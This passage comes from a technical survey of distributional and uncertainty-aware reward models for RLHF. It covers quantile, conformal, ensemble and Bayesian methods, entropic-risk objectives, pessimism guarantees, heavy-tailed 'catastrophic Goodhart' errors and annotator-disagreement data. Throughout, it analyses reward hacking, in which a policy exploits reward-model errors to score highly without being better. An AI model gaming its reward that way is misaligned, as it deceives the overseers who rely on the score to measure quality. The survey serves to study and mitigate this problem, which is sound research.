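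Developers could switch to a true mixture without retraining anything by pooling the existing quantile estimates, weighted by g. This works because averaging the quantiles gives the same mean as mixing the distributions, and the gating network trains only on the mean. The weights would still not be shares of people. They are trained to predict which response wins a comparison, so a weight of 0.5 on safety wouldn't mean that half of users put safety first.

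The estimated distribution for a single attribute can have separate peaks. If half the labels for a certain kind of response are near 0.1 and half are near 0.9, the estimated quantiles can reflect both groups. But the quantiles describe how labels vary among responses with similar features, which is not necessarily how people's opinions of one response vary. The variation may come from disagreement, inconsistent raters, or differences between responses that the frozen features don't capture. The largest attribute dataset, UltraFeedback, consists of AI feedback, so its labels don't come from people. Training on raw, conflicting labels for the same response would represent disagreement more directly, but Dorka leaves this to future work.

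### Fitting the annotators' distribution

*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (Li et al., 2024) trains a model to predict the distribution of preferences among all the annotators. Dorka groups this model with those that only maximize the likelihood that the preferred response ranks higher, which differs from Li and colleagues' own description of the training target.

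The loss comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that measures the difference between two distributions by the least work needed to turn one into the other. Work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose half the annotators would rate a response 1 out of 5 and the other half would rate it 5. If a model predicts 3 for certain, all the probability has to move two points, so the work is 2. If it predicts an even split between 2 and 4, the work is 1. A loss based only on the probability given to the observed ratings would be the same for both predictions, because neither gives any probability to a 1 or a 5. Optimal transport gives the closer prediction a lower loss, which makes sense for ordered ratings.

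This approach requires knowing, or at least estimating, how opinions divide, but it avoids much of the guesswork of inferring a spread from single comparisons. Li and colleagues also include a method for updating the target distribution as preferences change.

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* doesn't assume that the reward distribution has a fixed shape. Its network takes the features e of a response and a candidate reward r, and returns a number f(e, r). The probability of r is proportional to exp(f(e, r)), so the distribution can have any number of peaks. The paper presents this as a generalization of both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, but the added flexibility alone doesn't supply the information that comparisons leave out.

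### A logistic judge with uncertain scores

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), by Sun and colleagues, combines normal distributions with the Bradley-Terry model. Each response again has a mean and a standard deviation, but a judge who prefers the higher-scoring response does so only with the logistic probability. The chance that response 1 beats response 2 is

∫∫ sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) × N(r₁ | μ₁, σ₁) × N(r₂ | μ₂, σ₂) dr₁ dr₂

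Here sigmoid is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and N(r | μ, σ) is the normal density. The sigmoid depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so Sun and colleagues reduce the double integral to a single one over z = r₁ − r₂, which is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂².

When the means differ by 1 and there is no spread, the formula gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of 73%. The probability falls to about 71% when both standard deviations are 0.5, and to about 62% when both are 2. The spread affects these predictions less than in the mean-and-variance model, because the logistic judge already accounts for much of the inconsistency in the labels.

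The judge's noise also fixes the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by ten would raise the 71% to about 91%, so some scales now fit the comparisons better than others. The scale still depends on an assumption about judges, since the data don't show how much of their inconsistency comes from a logistic choice and how much from varying rewards.

According to Hahami and colleagues, Sun and colleagues use the resulting uncertainty to penalize the policy. However, nothing in the likelihood makes σ larger for responses unlike the training data.

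### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

The intervals between estimated quantiles can be systematically too narrow, especially if the network has fitted its training data too closely. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to adjust prediction intervals until they cover the stated share of outcomes.

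They train one network to output all the quantiles of a response's score together, using the same pinball loss as Dorka. They use the median as the reward. The quantiles divide the range of scores into K intervals, each with an estimated probability of 1/K. They then calibrate on 20% of the training data, which they held out when training the network.

1. For each held-out response and each number m, find the narrowest block of m neighbouring intervals.
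2. Record the smallest m for which this block contains the response's actual score.
3. Sort the recorded numbers and choose the one that covers the desired share of responses. For 90% coverage with 999 held-out responses, this is the 900th smallest.
4. For any new response, use the narrowest block with the chosen number of intervals as the prediction interval.

With K = 20, blocks of 18 intervals should give about 90% coverage if the original quantiles are accurate. If the quantiles are too close together, calibration will increase the block to 19 or 20 intervals. The number of intervals is the same for all responses, but the block is wider for responses whose quantiles are further apart.

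Pan and colleagues prove that the intervals cover at least the desired share of new scores on average if the new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. RLHF breaks this condition as the policy changes, and they acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals less reliable.

They also prove a stronger result, that coverage approaches the desired level for nearly every individual response as the data grow. The proof requires, among other conditions, that each response's true score distribution have a single peak. This rules out a response that half of people love and half hate, for which a single interval has to include middle scores that hardly anyone would give.

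Pan and colleagues interpret a wide interval as a sign that the reward model is uncertain about a response and has scored it unreliably. But Dorka uses the same loss on the same kind of data and calls the result aleatoric uncertainty. Dorka's reading is closer to what the loss estimates, since a perfectly trained model's quantiles would still be far apart wherever labels vary. Calibration allows for the model's errors, but only for their typical size on familiar data. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only how well it predicts held-out scores.

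### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

Methods for epistemic uncertainty generally keep the ordinary single-score model and measure how much its score could change while the model still fits the training data. Training an ensemble of full language models takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* concentrates on versions that need less.

One version trains several small networks, called heads, on the same features from one language model. Each head starts from different random weights and learns its own scores with the Bradley-Terry loss. The average of their scores is used as the reward, and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The heads should give similar scores where the training comparisons determine the score well, but their scores may differ elsewhere.

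The loss in *RewardUQ* has two further terms. One keeps each head's weights near their random starting values so that the heads stay diverse. The other keeps the scores centred on zero, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences and doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a head's scores. Suppose one head scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 11 and 10. Both score the first response one point higher than the second, but the standard deviation of the first response's score across the two heads is about 7. Without centring, an ensemble's uncertainty estimate could be large even when its heads give the same score differences.

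Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own small add-on weights in every layer, trained separately, so members can differ in the features they use. Monte Carlo dropout trains one model and scores each response several times, randomly switching off part of the final layer's input each time. In *RewardUQ*, this model is a language model trained directly on the comparisons, and its implied reward for a response depends on how much more likely it makes that response than the reference model does.

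Small ensembles give rough estimates of variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the relative error is about 71% with five members. Members trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, so their scores agree and the estimated uncertainty is low.

A Bayesian last layer gives a spread without training several models. The reward is a linear function of the features z, so r = θ · z for a vector of weights θ. Instead of one best θ, the method estimates a normal distribution over all plausible values, and this implies a normal distribution for the reward of every response. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, its standard deviation is

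u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + sum over comparisons of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The vectors z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ (unrelated to Dorka's λ) sets the strength of the prior favoring small weights. H measures roughly how much information the comparisons provide about each direction in feature space.

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the data consist of 99 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. The diagonal entries of H are then 100 for the first feature and 1 for the second. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because the data contain no evidence about the second feature.

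H is the same whether the judges in those 99 comparisons were unanimous or evenly split. The full Bayesian formula, which *RewardUQ* simplifies to save computation, weights each comparison by how uncertain its predicted outcome is, so comparisons with predicted probabilities near 50% count the most. An even split therefore makes the reward distribution narrower than unanimity would, whereas in a mean-and-variance model it tends to make the distribution wider.

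The method relies heavily on the language model's features. If the model represents a long dialogue in verse much like ordinary prose, the formula will treat the dialogue as familiar and give it a small uncertainty.

### The constructions side by side

| Construction | Output for each response | Training data | What the spread mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Normal distribution | Comparisons | Aleatoric |
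| Categorical | Probabilities on ten fixed values | Comparisons | Aleatoric |
| Quantile regression with gating | 19 quantiles | Scores for attributes, plus comparisons for the gating network | Aleatoric, but with conflict between attributes averaged away |
| Optimal transport | Distribution of annotators' preferences | The annotators' distribution of preferences | Aleatoric |
| Logistic judge with uncertain scores | Normal distribution | Comparisons | Aleatoric, though used to penalize the policy |
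| Conformal quantiles | Median and calibrated interval | Scores, some held out | Aleatoric, plus typical error on familiar data |
| Ensemble | Several scores | Comparisons | Epistemic |
| Bayesian last layer | Normal distribution | Comparisons and fixed features | Epistemic |

Developers who need to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can train an ensemble of reward models that each predict a mean and a variance for a response's score. The average of the predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. Adding the two gives the total variance of the score.

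Suppose two such models both give a divisive joke a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. The average variance is 9 and the variance of the means is 0, for a total of 9. For a dialogue in verse, one model predicts a mean of 2 and the other a mean of 8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average variance is 0.25 and the variance of the means is 9, for a total of 9.25. A penalty on total variance would treat the two responses almost identically, although only the dialogue's average score is uncertain.

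## What theory says about turning a distribution into a risk-averse objective

Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO need one number for each response, so a developer with a distributional reward model has to choose how to summarize the distribution, and that choice can change which response scores highest.

### Several summaries of the same two responses

Suppose the reward for response A follows a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1.2, while the reward for response B has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.4. A is better on average, but B is more predictable. If the two are independent, A's reward is higher 65% of the time.

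| Summary | A | B | When it prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.50 | Never |
| Lower quantile, at 10% | −0.54 | −0.01 | Level below about 27% |
| CVaR, at 10% | −1.11 | −0.20 | Share below about 61% |
| Mean minus λ times variance, λ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | λ above 0.39 |
| Minimum of five draws, on average | −0.40 | 0.03 | Three or more draws |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.42 | β below 1.28 |

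A quantile of a normal distribution is μ + zσ, where z is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. Responses A and B have equal quantiles when 1.0 + 1.2z = 0.5 + 0.4z, which gives z = −0.625, the 27% quantile. CVaR switches to B at a much higher level because it averages over the whole lower tail, including the far end, where A's wider spread gives it much lower values.

Taking the minimum over an ensemble has no explicit setting for caution, but adding members makes the rule more cautious even if the distribution of possible scores stays the same. With two independent members, A still has the higher average minimum, 0.32 against 0.27 for B. With three, B has the higher average minimum, 0.16 against −0.02 for A.

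Dorka's objective uses exponential utility, the expected value of −exp(−r/β). Entropic risk is an increasing function of exponential utility, so the two always rank individual responses in the same order. Entropic risk is also in the same units as the reward, so a KL penalty can be subtracted from it. For a normal distribution, entropic risk equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), so the two rows of the table agree.

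### Entropic risk as the result of a game

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived entropic risk from a game against an adversary. The reward model supplies a distribution p for a response's reward. The adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The cautious value of the response is

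minimum over Q of { average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p) }

The solution takes three steps.

1. Let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and define Q\*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / C. This is p with low rewards made more likely.
2. Substituting Q\* into the definition of KL shows that, for every Q, the quantity in braces equals β × KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log C.
3. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The adversary's best choice is therefore Q\*, and the cautious value is −β log C.

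This is the formula for entropic risk. (The paper reaches it with a Lagrange multiplier instead.)

If eight of the ten reward models in an ensemble score a response 2 and the other two score it −1, the mean is 1.4. With β = 1, the adversary raises the share of −1 from 20% to 83%. This lowers the average to −0.50, and adding the KL penalty of 0.93 gives a total of 0.43.

The game also explains the two limits of entropic risk: a large β makes distortion too expensive, which leaves the mean, and a small β makes it nearly free, which leaves the ensemble's minimum. The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

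μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here κ₃ is the third central moment, which is negative if the distribution has a long lower tail. Stopping after the second term gives the exact answer for a normal distribution and an approximation for any other. For the ten scores, whose population variance is 1.44, the approximation is good only if β is large:

| β | Exact entropic risk | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|
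| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.2 |

At β = 1 the variance formula isn't cautious enough, because it ignores the long lower tail. At β = 0.2 it gives −2.2, although no member of the ensemble scored the response below −1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. (They divide by K − 1 rather than K when estimating the variance of K scores, which would make the last two values 0.6 and −2.6.)

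A variance penalty can also lower a response's value because a reward model scored it higher. Suppose one of the eight members that gave a 2 gives a 10 instead. The mean rises to 2.2, but the variance rises to 8.16, so at β = 1 the variance formula falls from 0.68 to −1.88. The exact entropic risk rises slightly, from 0.43 to 0.45. The drop in the variance formula may be desirable if a lone high score is probably a mistake, but the game does not justify it.

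Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula for ensembles of three to ten members, which are too small to estimate the later terms of the expansion. The exact formula also tends to give overestimates on small samples. Suppose 20% of all possible reward models would give a response −1 and the rest would give it 2. There is a 33% chance that an ensemble of five contains none of the 20%, in which case all five members give the response a 2 and both formulas return 2.

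The adversary can change the weights of scores that have nonzero probability under p but cannot introduce new ones, which is also the main weakness of the game as a model of reward hacking. If every reward model overrates long answers, the cautious value will overrate them too, at any β.

The paper also proposes setting λ to 1/(2β), using the β from the KL penalty, instead of tuning it. With β = 0.1, λ is 5, which would give response A a value of −6.2 and response B −0.3. With a penalty this large, these values depend heavily on accurate variance estimates. The paper contains no experiments, so whether the default works in training is an open question.

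### The optimistic version

The same paper derives a second formula, in which uncertainty raises the reward:

β log E[exp(r/β)]

The optimistic objective comes from a Bayesian reading of RLHF, in which the reference model is the prior and training conditions on a response being "optimal". This reading assumes that the probability of being optimal is exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. When r is uncertain, Bayes' rule averages exp(r/β) over its distribution. The exponential function curves upwards, so high rewards raise the average more than low ones reduce it. The ensemble with eight 2s and two −1s gets an effective reward of 1.79 at β = 1, well above its mean of 1.4. For a normal distribution, the formula is μ + σ²/(2β), which adds the variance term that the pessimistic formula subtracts.

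Hahami and colleagues write the optimistic and pessimistic objectives as one expression with a plus or minus sign. They choose the minus sign, which gives the pessimistic objective, to prevent reward hacking. The mathematics alone doesn't justify that choice, so it needs a separate argument.

### Whether to be risk-averse at all

A simple argument supports using the mean. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proves that a policy's expected reward, being an average, depends on the distribution of rewards only through each response's mean. If the distribution is a correct posterior, meaning that its probabilities are the right ones given the data, then the mean is the expected true quality. Choosing B over A then gives up half a point on average, however uncertain the rewards are.

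The response with the highest score tends to be overrated. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with three responses, in which the worst has the highest estimated reward and by far the widest uncertainty interval. A policy that follows the estimates shifts towards that response. Even if 16 responses are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the one with the highest score is overrated by about 1.8 points on average.

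However, this is an argument against treating raw estimates as posterior means. Suppose true quality varies between responses with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior mean is then the estimate divided by 1 + σ², where σ² is the estimate's error variance. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6. The response with the more reliable estimate now ranks first, without any aversion to risk. Shrinkage also raises an estimate of −3 with an error variance of 4 to −0.6, whereas a pessimistic penalty would lower it further.

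The second reply is that posteriors are unreliable far from the data, so caution guards against errors in the distribution itself. This is the more persuasive case for pessimism in RLHF, but it works only if the estimated spread still widens on unfamiliar responses.

A third reply is that some harms outweigh gains of the same size. Wrong advice about a drug dose can do more damage than an unusually good answer can make up for, and Bradley-Terry scores don't measure damage. A risk-averse objective can correct for this, but so can a reward that counts serious harms at their full weight, and with such a reward the mean is again the right summary. How steeply the objective should penalize low scores then depends on a judgement about harm, not on the reward model's accuracy. When the spread comes from disagreement among people, that judgement also includes whose objections count, because optimizing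 a lower quantile gives more weight to the people who like a response least.

### Risk within a response and across a policy

So far, each summary has applied to the score distribution of a single response. A policy gives many different responses, and their rewards vary too. Compare two policies:

- Every response of the first policy has an even chance of being worth 0 or 2.
- Half the responses of the second policy are certainly worth 0, and the other half are certainly worth 2.

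Pooling all responses gives both policies the same distribution of rewards, half 0 and half 2, which has an entropic risk of 0.57 when β = 1. But if a developer calculates entropic risk for each response and then averages, the first policy gets 0.57 and the second gets 1.0, because none of the second policy's responses has an uncertain reward.

Whether to apply risk aversion to the pooled distribution or to each response separately depends on the purpose. Protecting users from bad answers requires the pooled distribution, because a worthless answer is just as bad for the user when the reward model is sure that it is worthless. To guard against reward model errors, the developer should consider each response separately, since a score of 0 that is certainly correct contains no error. Dorka's objective averages exponential utility over everything the policy writes, so it depends only on the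 pooled distribution. The formula of Hahami and colleagues applies to each response separately.

Uncertainty about a policy's average reward differs from uncertainty about the reward of each response, because errors can cancel between responses. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 2 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2. Taking the minimum for each response gives 0 both times. But a policy that gives each response half the time has an average reward of 1 under both models, so its worst-case average is 1. Errors that all responses share, such as a general preference for long answers, don't cancel. Penalizing every response separately is therefore more cautious than penalizing the policy's average, and the extra caution may be unnecessary when errors are unrelated.

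### A guarantee for pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that pessimism can succeed where the ordinary estimate fails. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the true reward is θ · φ, where φ is a known vector of features of the prompt and response, and θ is an unknown vector of weights. Their method fits θ to the comparisons as usual, then considers every θ close enough to the fitted one to be plausible. It gives each policy its lowest average reward under any plausible θ, which works out as

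θ̂ · (φ̄ − v) − f × √( (φ̄ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ̄ − v) )

Here θ̂ is the fitted vector, φ̄ is the average of the features over the policy's responses, and f sets the size of the plausible region. Σ measures how much the comparisons vary in each feature direction, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well defined. The penalty resembles the uncertainty formula for a Bayesian last layer, but it is computed once, from the policy's average features.

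The penalty needs the reference vector v because comparisons measure only differences. In the paper's example, responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) share the first feature, so comparing them gives information only about the second. With v = 0, the penalty for the first response can be arbitrarily large because the shared feature is unmeasured. Setting v to the features of the second response removes the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

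With high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times √(d/n), multiplied by a coverage term. Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. The coverage term measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses. The comparisons don't need to cover bad responses, because the penalty keeps the policy away from those. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

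The ordinary estimate has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-response problem in which a policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A case with three responses shows how more data can fail to help. Suppose every comparison is between the best response and the second-best, except one, which is between the best response and a third whose reward is one point lower than the best. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, the fitted reward ranks it first, whether there are a hundred other comparisons or a million. A pessimistic method discounts the third response because its score is based on one comparison.

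A constant that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards weakens the guarantee. If rewards can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, it multiplies the bound by about 150. The method also can't be applied directly to a reward model whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping the policy close to the reference model serves a similar purpose, but a KL penalty discourages every departure from that model, including those that the comparisons support well.

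### Moving less where the reward is uncertain

Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and restricts how much the policy can change the probability of responses whose reward is uncertain. Banerjee and Gopalan compare two policies that maximize the same estimated reward, each within a limited distance of the reference policy. For the second policy, the distance measure gives more weight to changes where the reward has a higher variance. They prove that this policy is no more likely than the first to end up worse than the reference policy.

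Suppose that on each of two prompts, a policy can shift probability from one response to another, and that both shifts would improve true quality by 1 point per unit of probability. The estimated improvement has an error variance of 0.25 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. The ordinary policy shifts probability in proportion to the estimates and has a 17% chance of lowering overall quality. The variance-aware policy first divides each estimate by its error variance, which reduces the chance to 2% by putting more of the change where the estimate is reliable. The size of the limit on the policy's change doesn't affect either figure.

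In a simulation with 1,000 responses and error variances between 3 and 100, both methods had an average return of about 4.64, but the standard deviation was 0.04 for the variance-aware method and 0.13 for the ordinary one. When all the variances were between 70 and 100, the two methods performed about the same because there was little difference in reliability to exploit.

The proof assumes that errors are normal, independent between responses and zero on average, with known variances. If a reward model overrates all long answers, its errors are not independent, and they do not average to zero over long answers.

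For training, Banerjee and Gopalan use a KL penalty weighted by variance. They state that the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(R/(βσ²)), where R is the estimated reward. This formula can't be right in general, because it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. With β = 1, the exponent is 0.7 for response A and 3.1 for response B. Subtracting 2 from both estimated rewards leaves every Bradley-Terry prediction unchanged, but the exponents become −0.7 and −9.4, so A's is now larger. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives (R − m)/(βσ²) instead, where the constant m makes the probabilities sum to one. Shifting all rewards then shifts m by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged. In the corrected version, high variance keeps a response's probability close to a fixed fraction of its old value, whether its estimated reward is high or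 low.

### What averaging can and can't remove

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a theorem in May 2026 that supports using the plain average of an ensemble's scores, with no penalty for disagreement. Suppose rewards are bounded and n reward models are independent draws from a training process whose average score for every response is correct. Then a policy trained on the models' mean score approaches the quality of one trained on the true reward as n grows. The bound on the gap shrinks as 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it.

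The crucial condition is that the models are right on average. Penalizing the ensemble's spread doesn't remove errors that all the models share, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave to future work.

### Errors with heavy tails

How much damage errors do also depends on how often extreme ones occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for a power law.

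If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives responses scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average score by at least about 10 points with a KL of only about 0.15. A policy that gives responses scoring above 100,000 one time in ten thousand raises it as much, with a KL of about 0.002. With an exponential tail, the first policy would have a KL of about 10.

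When the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the reference model, because a tiny KL can't change average true quality by much. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove only that such policies exist, and think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely produce a different policy. The danger is greater if developers cap the KL or adjust the penalty to hit a target.

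Taking the minimum over an ensemble doesn't remove a heavy tail. If five reward models have independent errors that each exceed t with probability 1/t³, all five exceed t with probability 1/t¹⁵, which still falls more slowly than any exponential. Bounding the reward does remove the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort the objective where extreme outcomes are real. A stock-trading system with clipped rewards, for example, would be penalized no more for a very large loss than for one at the clipping limit. Entropic risk can break down when rewards have a heavy lower tail, because the average of exp(−r/β) can be infinite. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR as a more robust alternative in that case.

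The evidence on real reward models is limited but fairly reassuring. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for Llama 2's responses looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by 13 units and reward by about 0.02 points. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and reward models may have changed since.

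Light tails are not sufficient for safety. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. In practice, overoptimization happens anyway, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality. They show that errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. In their example, quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has a variance of 4 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Demanding a very high proxy score then selects almost exclusively from the mediocre group, since only its members can get there by luck. (The paper gives the limiting average quality as 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the least luck, but in either case quality stops improving.)

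A risk-averse objective could help in this example. The mediocre responses are the ones with a wide error distribution, so penalizing the error variance would lower their scores without changing those of the excellent responses.

### Worst-case value or worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues argue that judging a policy by its worst-case reward is too pessimistic. Their adversary changes the scores of all possible responses to a prompt, with a limit δ on the total change, so a policy can hedge by spreading its probability over several responses. The adversary in the entropic-risk game instead distorts the distribution for one response at a time.

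The adversary minimizes the policy's reward by using its whole budget on the policy's most probable response. The worst-case value is therefore the average proxy reward minus δ times that response's probability. This penalty doesn't depend on how the proxy ranks the response, so it just encourages the policy to spread probability more evenly across responses.

One proposed alternative is to minimize worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the policy's reward and the reward of the best possible policy under the same changed scores. The adversary now has to make some alternative look better than the policy's choices, and its best candidate is a response with a high proxy score and a low probability under the policy. The resulting policy gives most of its probability to the top response and spreads the rest over responses with nearly as high proxy scores.

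Take three responses with proxy scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a budget of δ = 2.

| Objective | Probabilities | Reward if the proxy is right | Reward if the true scores are 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Worst-case regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Worst-case value | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret policy has a true reward at least as high as the worst-case-value policy. But if the ranking is correct, the best choice is to follow the proxy without hedging, so the theorem shows that regret loses no more than worst-case value when caution is unnecessary. In the last column, where the proxy overrates the top response by two points, the order reverses and worst-case value does best. In the paper's own experiment, regret did better, and the worst-case-value policy peaked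 below ordinary GRPO.

A second pair of bounds doesn't assume a correct ranking. The bound for worst-case value depends on how much the best policy relies on responses that are rare in the reward model's training data, while the bound for regret depends on how much its use of these responses differs from that of other plausible policies. Suppose rare responses make up 1% of the data and the best policy gives them half the time. The first measure is then 50. If every plausible alternative gives them between 49% and 51% of the time, the second measure is 1, because an error in their scores affects all these policies almost equally. When the plausible policies rely on different rare responses, the second measure can be larger than the first, which makes the regret bound the weaker of the two.

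## What annotation data show about disagreement

A reward model can learn annotator disagreement only if that disagreement is predictable from the text of a prompt and its responses. Until 2024, researchers could hardly check whether preference data contain such disagreement, because public datasets had either one annotator per comparison or a single merged label. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024; final version at ICML 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual judgements behind two datasets, with help from their creators, and analysed where annotators differed.

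### How often annotators disagree

Four annotators judged each of the roughly 10,000 response pairs in MultiPref. They picked the better response or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues converted these ratings into preferences, treating a gap of 1 as slight and a gap of 2 or more as significant.

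"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" defines preferences as diverging when annotators disagree about which response is better, unless all of them reported only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, preferences diverge on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The paper also reports a quadratic weighted Cohen's κ of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it weights large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

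The definition of disagreement is broad enough to include pairs where one annotator significantly prefers response A and another slightly prefers B. In the test sets, annotators had significant preferences in both directions for only 15% of MultiPref pairs and 12% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Random slips could produce much of the disagreement between annotators. If four annotators had the same opinion but each independently marked the wrong response 10% of the time, they would fail to all agree on 34% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, a preference is the difference between two ratings, so a slip in either rating can change it.

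Agreement also depends on what annotators rate. *Poolwise* (2026) compares single HelpSteer2 annotators with the others who rated the same response, and finds a reliability of 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, but only 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. Reliability for coherence could be low even if annotators share the same idea of it, because nearly all responses may be coherent, leaving little real variation to agree on.

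### Why they disagree

Zhang and colleagues read examples to find out how much disagreement comes from more than careless mistakes. They developed a list of ten causes using 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
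| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. In one verbosity case, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. In one underspecification case, a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The model introduces itself as a server in one response and shows a command prompt in the other.

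The coders agreed moderately well. Their κ was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, counting only identical sets of causes as a match. Krippendorff's α, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The frequencies are rough, since a share of 38% in a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve individual preferences or ambiguous prompts, and that most are not annotator errors. This is reasonable, but the coders inferred the causes from the texts. If two responses differ greatly in length, people could reasonably disagree about them, but length may not be why they did. Many pairs on which everyone agrees presumably differ in length too. The study also has no repeated judgements by the same person, which Saravanan and colleagues recommend for distinguishing firm preferences from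 inconsistency. Until someone collects such judgements, the list of causes is better supported than the 75% figure.

The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why disputes about safety refusals appear there and not in HelpSteer2. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, December 2024) proposes a simpler division between prompts that allow several correct answers and pairs of responses that are too alike to tell apart. Most of the causes in the table are closer to the first kind. If the table is representative, penalizing disagreement would mainly affect style.

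Developers often discard pairs on which annotators disagree. The original HelpSteer2 release left out samples with high disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) releases such samples but doesn't train reward models on them, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. The table suggests that both happen and that subjectivity is the more common cause.

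### Ordinary reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, either on the majority label for each pair or on every annotator's label separately. On held-out pairs, they measured how decisive each model was by the probability it gave to the response it scored higher.

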